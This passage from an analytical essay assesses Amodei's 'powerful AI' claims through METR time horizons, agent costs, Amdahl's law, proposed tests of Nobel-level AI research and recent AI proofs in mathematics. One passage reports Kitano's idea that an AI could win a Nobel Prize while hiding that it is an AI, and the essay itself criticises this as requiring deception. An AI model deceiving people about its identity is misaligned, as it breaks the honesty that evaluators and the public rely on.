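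Amodei bases the range of 10 to 100 on a footnote about reading and writing. In 2024, AI systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A person reading 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word page, which makes the AI about 60 times faster. A typist at 40 words a minute needs about 12 minutes to write the page, or 37 times as long as the AI. These ratios fit his range, but they don't measure progress on a problem. A model that writes 30 pages of intermediate reasoning for each page of its answer takes about ten minutes per page, hardly faster than the typist.

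Extra copies cannot always replace speed. If a proof needs ten years of human thought and each step depends on the last, one copy working at ten times human speed takes a year, and a million such copies take just as long. Unlike human scientists, who have different educations, copies of one model probably also share the same blind spots, so if one copy cannot solve a problem, the rest may not be able to either.

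METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has tested something close to this exchange of people for machines. It calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human workers achieve the same improvement for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make the training 1 percent faster. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, and estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Above those budgets, people achieved more for the same money. The estimates come from one contest, in which people had already found the easier improvements, and newer models may do better. They still give reason to doubt that ten times as much machine work is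 worth ten times as many researchers.

Companies already run many copies at once, though on a far smaller scale than Amodei describes. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a news report summarising OpenAI's figures, says the company's coding agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents simultaneously. The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Together, these figures imply very roughly $400 for an eight-hour agent day, so a million agents working around the clock would cost more than $1 billion a day. A developer pays less than list price to run its own model, but a million agents would still be expensive.

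### How METR measures autonomy

The usual measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a system with a time horizon of 12 hours might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes.

METR begins by collecting tasks, mostly in software, and timing people on them. Its original study combined three collections to place very weak and very strong models on one scale. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one contained 66 small steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, while another gave experts eight hours per problem. The blog post *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks* describes how METR paid its human testers extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the tester gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours.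 METR set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

AI models then attempt the same tasks. In the original study, METR gave them no time limit and a generous limit on the amount of text they could process, so they failed only through wrong answers. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

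p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

where t is the task's length, p(t) is the chance of success, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the 50 percent time horizon. METR also reports the length at which the curve passes through 80 percent.

The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If H is 12 hours and k is 1, the 80 percent horizon is 3 hours, the 90 percent horizon is 80 minutes, and the 99 percent horizon is about 7 minutes. Amodei compares powerful AI to a smart employee, and few employers would keep someone who failed half of their assignments.

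The 50 percent horizon has risen very quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached roughly 16 hours, according to the newsletter *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, which also reports METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy.

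*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page tracking these results, gives a stronger warning that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails and enough that it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit was. If a suite has five very long tasks and a model solves three, one lucky or unlucky attempt changes its success rate on them from 60 percent to 80 or 40.

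Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. She also calls the task collection nearly saturated, meaning that the best models score too high on it to be distinguished. Changing the tasks can move the results considerably, even below 16 hours. When METR (2026) revised its collection in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent.

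METR published new results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using some tasks far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are rounded and second-hand, and the lengths of the new tasks are themselves estimates, so the uncertainty that Cotra describes probably remains.

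### From a working week to tasks of weeks

Amodei's standard is a system that can take on tasks of "hours, days, or weeks". A working week is about 40 hours, so GPT-6 Astra's horizon barely reaches the "weeks" range. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach four working weeks at 50 percent success in about seven more months. With k equal to 1, the 80 percent horizon would then be one week. On METR's tasks, the best systems are close to Amodei's standard, or at least one or two years away if he meant near-certain success.

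Agents are much further from handling week-long tasks in real work. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Fitting a curve like METR's to the midpoints of these ranges gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend, but it started from a far lower level. Reaching a working week would take more than four further doublings.

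The same rough fit shows the 80 percent horizon barely growing, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The exact values are unreliable because the fit extends the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The agents seem to be succeeding at some longer jobs while remaining unreliable at fairly short ones. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the mix of jobs they gave the agents as the models improved, which would also affect the figures.

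METR's own list of the ways its tasks are unrealistic plausibly explains the difference between the two sets of results. According to the list, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few require careful use of a scarce resource or penalize a single mistake. The time horizon is still useful as a rough upper limit on autonomy, because a system that cannot finish a tidy, self-contained task of a certain length is unlikely to finish a messy one. Witkin's conclusion that the measure is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers therefore seems too strong.

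In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all. The time a task takes doesn't always reflect how hard it is. Copying out a telephone directory takes days but needs no insight, while seeing the flaw in a proof may take only a minute but be something few people could manage. Marcus also describes one of METR's tasks, writing a program to match payments, which has a 3,000-word specification. Instructions that complete give the model little reason to ask for clarification, though doing so when necessary is part of what Amodei means by autonomy.

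METR's November update begins to address this with tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth doing is a large part of a project that lasts for weeks, so these failures probably matter more for Amodei's third property than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks.

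### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei thinks that how much a system with all six properties could achieve would depend on the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a task and over what timescale. He also thinks intelligence can find ways around some of the limits he lists.

| Limit | Amodei's example | How intelligence might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed | Learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals |
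| Missing data | Physicists lack the data to choose between theories | Help to build a larger particle accelerator |
| Complexity | Small errors grow too fast for long predictions | He suggests none for truly chaotic systems |
| Human institutions | Legal requirements on clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

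Chaotic systems show how low the returns can be. If an error in a forecast doubles every day, making the initial measurements a million times more precise extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because 2^20 is roughly a million.

Slow experiments also limit how much AI can speed up research. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI does everything else 10 times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. At 100 times human speed, it goes 1.98 times as fast, and however fast the AI is, the project can't go more than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It seems at first to rule out Amodei's prediction that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

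The law limits how quickly one project can finish, but not how many can run at once. Amodei argues that many of biology's major discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. This is why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The first could come from running more projects, while the second would depend on an unrealistic number of experiments working the first time. Besides more intelligence, running more projects takes more laboratories and equipment, which are slower to add than copies of a model.

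As evidence that smarter researchers would speed up biology, he points out that the same few people often make the major discoveries and that many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. The example is good but relies on hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many bacterial oddities, and a very clever reader of their papers would still have needed experiments to find out which one mattered.

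Some people expect these limits to be tighter than Amodei does. He names the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the concern that real-world data or social factors would leave little for superior intelligence to add, though he doubts that they fully hold this view. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy questions how much extra intelligence helps even in designing better AI. In chess, extra computing power brings diminishing gains. If machine design is similar, and intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to the logarithm of its current level, then intelligence at time T grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. This argument, if correct, would contradict Amodei's assumption that AI will keep getting smarter quickly even when its effects on the world slow down.

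Early evidence from the laboratories does not show such a slowdown. A METR study of Anthropic estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before and found no strong diminishing returns. However, Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the limits on AI are looser than arguments from computational complexity suggest, partly because a small advantage in intelligence can have a disproportionate effect. For example, a chess player who wins 55 percent of games will win a 101-game match about 84 percent of the time. The argument is strong for war, business and other contests, where a narrow win may be enough to take everything, but weaker for medicine, where there is no rival to beat.

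## How Nobel-level research could be tested

METR's tasks come with instructions and a scoring rule, so someone has already decided what is worth doing and what counts as success. Scientists have to decide both themselves. The table divides research into five stages and shows how much of each an exam question can cover.

| Stage | What an exam question can cover |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Nothing, because the examiner has already chosen it |
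| Forming a hypothesis | A little, if the examiner knows a good hypothesis to mark against |
| Designing and running the work | Calculations, programs and written plans, but not months of experiments |
| Judging the result | Finding errors in a result that the examiner supplies |
| Persuading others | Almost nothing, because the examiner already accepts the right answer |

AI systems now do extremely well on the part that exams cover. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. The testers estimated that a world-class expert would need nearly a day for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46. The testers at first thought several of Astra's answers were wrong, but after consulting experts they found the mistakes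 in their own solutions. However, the problems called for known methods, not fundamentally new discoveries.

Researchers at Yale and elsewhere found similar faults in six older physics tests. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, they reviewed 250 AI answers that graders had marked wrong and found physics errors in only 12. The other problems included ambiguous questions, incorrect reference answers and bad grading. Making a test harder helps little if the people who write and grade it make more mistakes than the AI does.

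John Sous, a physicist at Yale, expects AI to do very well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. He thinks interesting physics begins before the problem is well defined, when scientists come across something confusing and build a model to explain it.

### Wolf's objection

In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, used this distinction to object to Amodei. He argues that answering hard questions and asking new ones are different skills, and that AI developers train and test their models only for answering. If current trends continue, he expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of a country of geniuses.

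Wolf draws partly on his own experience. He was an excellent student who could predict exam questions, and was shocked to become a mediocre researcher who struggled to doubt what he had learned. He argues that great scientists are not just better versions of good students. Copernicus proposed that the earth orbits the sun against all the knowledge of his day, and Einstein began special relativity by assuming that the speed of light is the same for every observer, which defied common sense. Language models learn by predicting likely text, but Fortune (2025) quotes Wolf's view that big discoveries are rarely the most likely ideas.

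Some of Wolf's examples are weaker than they look. Einstein did fail his first entrance exam for ETH Zurich, but he was only 16 and did well in mathematics and physics. Wolf, like Amodei, cites CRISPR. He says biologists had regarded it as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but they confirmed that function only in 2007. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published their gene-editing paper five years later. Gene editing with CRISPR seems to have come more from a steady series of experiments than from a question nobody had dared to ask.

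Wolf also sets a higher bar than Amodei. He remembers Amodei's phrase as a "country of Einsteins", and estimates that real paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year. There are three science Nobels a year, so even if every paradigm shift won one, one or two of the three would go to lesser work. A system could therefore match a typical laureate without meeting Wolf's bar.

The biologist Hiroaki Kitano had already replied to the claim that asking the right question matters most. In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), he recalls that early AI researchers thought brute force would never work for a game as complex as chess, and that computing power and machine learning proved them wrong. He thinks an AI scientist could do something similar by generating and testing enormous numbers of hypotheses, without guessing in advance which ones will matter.

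Kitano supports this with two discoveries that came from searching and did not depend on a heretical question. Shinya Yamanaka set out to return adult cells to a state like that of stem cells, and searched for the combination of four factors that achieved it. The discovery of plastics that conduct electricity began when an intern mistakenly used far too much of a chemical and Hideki Shirakawa noticed the film that formed.

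However, Kitano admits that science differs from games. The number of possible hypotheses may be infinite, scientific descriptions are often inexact, and experiments are slow and expensive. The last point is the main difficulty for his reply, because no laboratory can run millions of projects to learn which questions are good, as a chess program can play millions of games to learn which openings are good. The search would need a fast and inexpensive way to discard bad questions, which is close to the "scientific taste" that the physicist Suvrat Raju finds missing in current models, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*.

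Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more technical version of Wolf's objection in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He distinguishes induction (finding patterns in data) and deduction (deriving consequences from premises) from abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). He argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produced general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. According to The Decoder, he accepts that a model can choose among known explanations, as a doctor chooses among diseases, but not that it can invent a cause nobody has described.

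His main argument is that Einstein had almost no data to learn from. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and astronomers attributed its one known failure, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce.

This shows that prediction errors alone would not have led to general relativity, but they didn't lead Einstein to it either. Zahavy himself says that Einstein was motivated by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts at a distance, and the newer theories of electric and magnetic fields. He grants that an AI could find such a contradiction in the literature. It might still fail to find the right new premises, but calling it "structurally incapable" is too strong without an experiment to show that.

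### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*). If it could, Hassabis would call it AGI. Wolf suggests a similar test using a recent discovery that the model has not seen.

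In a rediscovery test, the judges already know what a prize-level answer looks like, so they don't have to wait decades to find out whether the answer is important. They can also repeat the test with other discoveries. If they give the system no hints, it has to find the question as well as the hypothesis.

But a 1911 cutoff is oddly late. Zahavy dates special relativity to 1905 and Einstein's idea that acceleration mimics gravity to 1907, so a model with that cutoff could read about both. It would still have to discover that gravity is the curvature of space and time, but it would start with some of the premises that Zahavy considers the hardest part. To test whether AI can also come up with those premises, the training text would have to end before 1905.

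Several groups have trained models on old text, but none has reported that its model rediscovered relativity. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Text ends | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 22 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 260 billion tokens |

GPT-1900 has come closest to the spirit of the test. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developer's description of one version, says that further training rewarded the model for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect. That version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. However, the developer chose the observations with hindsight. Physicists in 1900 faced many oddities, and much of the achievement was recognising which ones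 required new physics.

A smaller experiment with the Copernican revolution was also inconclusive. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a very small model fine-tuned on astronomy texts that put the earth at the centre. The fine-tuned model occasionally produced statements close to the idea of a moving earth, but the model without this fine-tuning did so more often. The study therefore does not show that the model reasoned its way towards Copernicus's theory, and it leaves open whether a larger model could.

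The shortage of old text will make it hard to do much better. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. There is even less text from before 1905. If a model that capable failed to discover relativity, we would learn very little about systems as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

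The training text is also hard to keep clean. The 13-billion-parameter model talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its text should end in 1930. Later facts can get in through introductions and footnotes that editors add to old books, or through documents with the wrong date. Modern software for reading scanned pages is more accurate than older software, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from the older software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

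Teaching a model to hold a conversation creates another leak. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate talkie's replies during training, which they acknowledge gives it some modern habits. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care with TypewriterLM, restricting its example answers to vocabulary from the historical documents. They also wrote a test of 2,344 events to check the model's knowledge and whether it stopped at the cutoff.

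Using a modern model would avoid the shortage of text, but the test would work only if the model could ignore the later discoveries in its training data. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to pretend the year is 1911 does not reliably achieve this. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead disguises famous discoveries as puzzles that avoid the field's vocabulary.

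*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how hard it is to disguise relativity. A model had to say which of two explanations was a real reinterpretation of the evidence. It was right 87 percent of the time with the original names and 48 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, when the researchers replaced the names. But it still recognised relativity every time from the equation.

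Memory cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy. Two of the five cases were invented, so the model could not have read about them, and its accuracy on these also fell, from 83 to 25 percent. The names probably conveyed useful information as well as reminding the model of history. Disguising names can therefore make a test unfair by removing information that the original scientists had.

Even a perfect version of Hassabis's test would be too strict for Amodei's definition. Almost every physicist alive in 1911, including the Nobel laureates, failed to discover general relativity. A system that also failed could still be as good as most of them.

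### Open problems on a fixed budget

The advantage of testing AI on unsolved problems is that nobody knows the answers, so nobody can leak them. Judges would publish a list of problems in advance, give the system a fixed amount of money and time for each, record every attempt, and ask specialists to check the answers. This would test the middle three stages of research, but not the choice of question.

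The design works best in mathematics, where a valid proof of a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis would settle the matter. It works less well in physics, because a consistent theory can still be wrong about the universe. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) uses general relativity as an example. The theory gave the right figure for Mercury's orbit without any adjustment, but astronomers already knew that figure. Physicists also wanted a prediction, and Einstein gave them one by calculating how much starlight should bend near the sun. Astronomers checked it during the eclipse of 1919, and later measurements with better instruments confirmed it.

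A November 2026 preprint shows how hard such research is to test. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed a new approach to quantum gravity after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. The 83-page preprint reproduces a known formula for black hole entropy and a known correction to it. These are good signs, but they are more like Einstein's explanation of a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit than his prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight, which astronomers confirmed later.

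The theory so far describes only space without matter, and RBC-Ukraine's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* notes that other physicists still have to check it and find out whether it makes measurable predictions that rival theories do not. So a judge who had set quantum gravity as an open problem could not yet grade the theory.

The judges would also have to know how hard each problem was, since a problem can stay open because excellent researchers have failed to solve it or simply because nobody has tried. Before the trial, they could ask specialists how much work had already gone into each problem. They would also need to search the literature, because a problem thought to be open sometimes has a solution in a forgotten paper.

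### Blind review and head-to-head trials

In a blind review, experts score a mix of papers by AI and papers by people, with the names removed. The AI can choose its own research questions, and it has to persuade experts who have no answer key to grade it against. According to IO+, one manuscript generated by Sakana AI's automated scientist scored above the average human acceptance threshold at a workshop of a large machine-learning conference. That is a real achievement, but a workshop paper is far below the level of Nobel Prize-winning research.

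Referees also judge the written paper and seldom repeat the experiments. An independent evaluation found that 42 percent of the same system's experiments failed because of coding errors. Checking a paper can also take much longer than writing it. Sky News Arabia describes another case in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper within hours, and people then spent weeks verifying the calculations.

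A more serious problem is that prize-level papers are rare. If a laureate writes 300 papers and one of them earns the prize, a random sample of ten has about a 3 percent chance of including it. The referees would usually be comparing the AI with the laureate's ordinary work.

A head-to-head trial is the only design that measures experts under the same conditions as the system, with the same problem, tools and amount of time. But equal time may not be fair when an AI works much faster and costs much less. A day of an expert's time might cost $1,000, which would pay for more than 300 attempts by Astra at $3 a problem. METR's expenditure horizon addresses this by comparing people and AI for equal money, but its experts optimised a training program and were not looking for a discovery.

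Time is a harder constraint. Laureates might agree to give a month, but few would make a prize-level discovery in it. The judges would have to set smaller tasks and assume that success at them predicts success at prize-level research. Wolf argues that it does not.

### Prizes and the Nobel Turing Challenge

A prize committee can judge all five stages together, including whether the question was worth asking. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for discoveries that are useful, have great impact and open a door to further understanding, according to *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, an October 2025 article reprinted by Scientific American. No exam could measure these qualities, but assessing them depends on judgement, and the evidence often takes years to appear.

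Kitano first proposed winning a Nobel Prize as a goal for AI in 2016. His 2021 Nobel Turing Challenge calls for an AI scientist that can do research on its own, make major discoveries and win the prize by 2050. The first part of the challenge requires the system to work very autonomously and produce discoveries at scale. The second requires it to choose its topics strategically and explain the value and reasoning of its work to others.

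Kitano wants a continuous flow of discoveries, so a single lucky one would not be enough. He also wants the system to find things that people do not know, and perhaps to do science in a different way, which is why he rejects rediscovery as a goal. The Nobel Prize is partly a symbol for this level of work.

The second half of the name comes from the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. Kitano would consider the challenge practically achieved once the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a potential winner was a person. A paper published by Japan's Cabinet Office calls it "the highest level of a Turing test" for an AI scientist to win the prize without anyone discovering that it is an AI.

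Winning a Nobel Prize while passing as human would be a poor test of research ability on its own. Hiding an identity for years requires deception, which has nothing to do with biology, and an openly artificial scientist would fail however good its discoveries were. It also couldn't win the prize under the current rules, because only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible. When AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, contributed to the 2024 chemistry prize, the committee honoured its developers.

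No system has yet met the challenge. Its organisers have mainly held workshops, such as OIST's *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop* in Tokyo in early 2024. Sony CSL, the laboratory that Kitano heads, still gives 2050 as the target. Ross King, one of the organisers, told the magazine that the question was whether it would take 10 years or 50. Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research laboratory FutureHouse, expected a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030 at the latest.

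The same article gives a reason for doubt. Doug Downey and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested 57 agents, which completed specific scientific tasks about 70 percent of the time but carried a project from idea to full report only 1 percent of the time. The gap could come from the number of steps in a project rather than from the lack of some special ability for whole projects. If a project has 13 steps and each independently succeeds 70 percent of the time, the whole succeeds about 1 percent of the time (0.7^13 ≈ 0.01). At 95 percent per step, it would succeed about half the time. The agents are also more than a year old.

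### How many researcher-years a trial needs

Suppose a laureate makes prize-level discoveries at random, at an average rate of one every 30 years. The chance of at least one discovery in T years of work is then 1 − e^(−T/30). For 90 researcher-years, which could mean three people working for 30 years or 90 people working for one, the results are:

| Rate, compared with a laureate | Expected discoveries | Chance of at least one |
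|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 | 95% |
| One third | 1 | 63% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 26% |
| One hundredth | 0.03 | 3% |

A trial of this length can distinguish a laureate from a scientist who is a hundredth as productive, but not from one who is a third as productive. If "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" meant making 20 percent more discoveries, the judges would need about 5,000 researcher-years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

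With AI, the judges could accumulate researcher-years quickly. A thousand copies, each working at one person's pace, would complete 90 researcher-years in 33 days if they did not have to wait for experiments. But if shared blind spots made the copies only as varied as ten independent scientists, the trial would take nine years.

Running many copies also makes it easy to confuse quantity with quality. In a month, a million copies, each one-hundredth as productive as a laureate, would do about 83,000 researcher-years of work and make an expected 28 prize-level discoveries. That would be very valuable to science, but no single copy would be as good as a laureate. The judges therefore have to divide the number of discoveries by the number of researcher-years.

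The assumed rate of one discovery in 30 years may be too high, because we identify laureates only after they succeed. If the rate were right, about 42 percent of those who made one prize-level discovery in a 30-year career would make another. Only four people have won two Nobel Prizes in science, fewer than one in a hundred science laureates. Committees may be reluctant to honour the same person twice, but some winners were probably also lucky.

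Luck could affect who wins. Suppose that for every scientist who makes prize-level discoveries at the assumed rate of one in 30 years, there are a hundred who make them at a hundredth of that rate. Over 30 years, the hundred would make about one such discovery between them, and the more productive scientist would have a 63 percent chance of making at least one. Most winners would then come from the less productive group. If a typical laureate's real rate were one discovery in 300 years, a trial would need 900 researcher-years for the same 95 percent chance of at least one discovery, and the standard for AI would be lower.

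The judges would also need to recognise a prize-level discovery. If the 90 researcher-years produced 900 papers and the judges mistook 1 percent of ordinary papers for prize-level work, they would pick about nine by mistake. A system that made discoveries at a laureate's rate would then appear to have made about 12, and a system at a hundredth of that rate about nine. Chance could easily explain that difference.

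Waiting makes these mistakes less likely, because it gives other scientists time to repeat the work and build on it. Yamanaka waited only six years for his prize, but many laureates wait for decades, so a trial that takes a month to run could take decades to judge. Even then, the committees can miss something important, as when Einstein's prize for 1921 cited the photoelectric effect and not relativity.

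### Selective reporting and the division of credit

A developer could also get a false success by running many trials and publishing the best one. If a system has a 3 percent chance of a prize-level discovery in one trial, it has a 95 percent chance of at least one in a hundred trials. The discovery would be real, but it would be weak evidence of the system's usual ability. Developers can prevent this by registering each trial before it starts and publishing the failures, as medical researchers already do.

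Contamination, the presence of answers in the training data, can affect tests of research as well as exams. In the test of 50 physics problems, turning off internet access barely changed the models' scores. The testers thought the models might have absorbed much of the literature, and could not rule out that this influenced the results. Nearly all of the solution to an open problem can already be in print, and a referee may not know that. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that organisations outside the AI laboratories keep test sets secret and continually write new ones. This works well for exams, but not for tests that require a great discovery, because nobody can produce new ones on demand.

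Human help is even harder to account for. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how the physicist Andrew Strominger took OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. He chose a problem that he could state clearly but that a concerted effort had failed to solve. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger and his colleagues then spent a week analysing the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper.

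Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI who worked on the paper, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "done by an AI". Of the five stages, the AI supplied the hypothesis and did most of the work, while people chose the question, checked the result and presented it to other physicists. Strominger said the physicists might have found a trick the next day or might never have solved the problem. We would need to know which would have happened to judge how much credit the AI deserves.

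Judges could estimate this by repeating the work without one of the partners. Imagine that a physicist and a model together solve 60 of 100 problems, the physicist alone solves 10, and the model alone solves 5. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages what each partner adds when joining first and when joining second:

- physicist: (10 + 55) ÷ 2 = 32.5 problems
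- model: (5 + 50) ÷ 2 = 27.5 problems

This is a reasonable way to share credit for a paper, but it would be a misleading measure of powerful AI. Amodei's definition requires the system to work on its own, so the relevant figure is 5. The judges should also vary the human partner. If the model did equally well with a graduate student as with Strominger, his expertise probably mattered less than it seemed. The gravity preprint has no such comparison, so nobody can say what Chandrasekaran would have achieved without Astra's 400 million tokens of work, or what Astra would have achieved alone.

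Comparing an AI with laureates also requires laureates' results on the same problems. The physics testers estimated how long an expert would need for each problem, but there is no measured human score to compare with Astra's 49 out of 50. If laureates in physics would solve 48 with a day for each problem, Astra is about as accurate as they are and far cheaper. If they would solve only 25, because most of the problems lie outside their specialities, Astra is well ahead of them at this kind of work.

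## What AI has done in mathematics

In mathematics, judges don't need a laureate's score on the same problems for comparison, because a proof is valid or invalid no matter who found it. Amodei's most concrete example of what powerful AI can do is "prove unsolved mathematical theorems". Taken literally, this standard would not be hard to meet, since there are thousands of open conjectures and a good doctoral student may settle one or two. A proof is evidence of laureate-level ability only if outstanding mathematicians had tried hard to find it, and it counts in an AI system's favour only to the extent that the system did the work.

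AI systems began to settle well-known problems in May 2026. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI announced that month that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's proposed answer to how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* recounts that in July an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed. Both problems had resisted good mathematicians for decades, so AI had met the definition's example, read literally, well before its most famous success in November.

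### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 while studying prime numbers. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Only one extension of this function to all other complex numbers except s = 1 is differentiable. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all of these other zeros lie on the critical line, the vertical line where the real part of s is 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians have the best possible control over how far the number of primes strays from its expected value.

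For example, a standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below one million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error in counting the primes below any x above about 2,700 is less than √x × ln(x) ÷ (8π), which is about 550 when x is one million. A zero with a real part of 0.9 would produce errors that grow roughly like x^0.9, much faster than √x.

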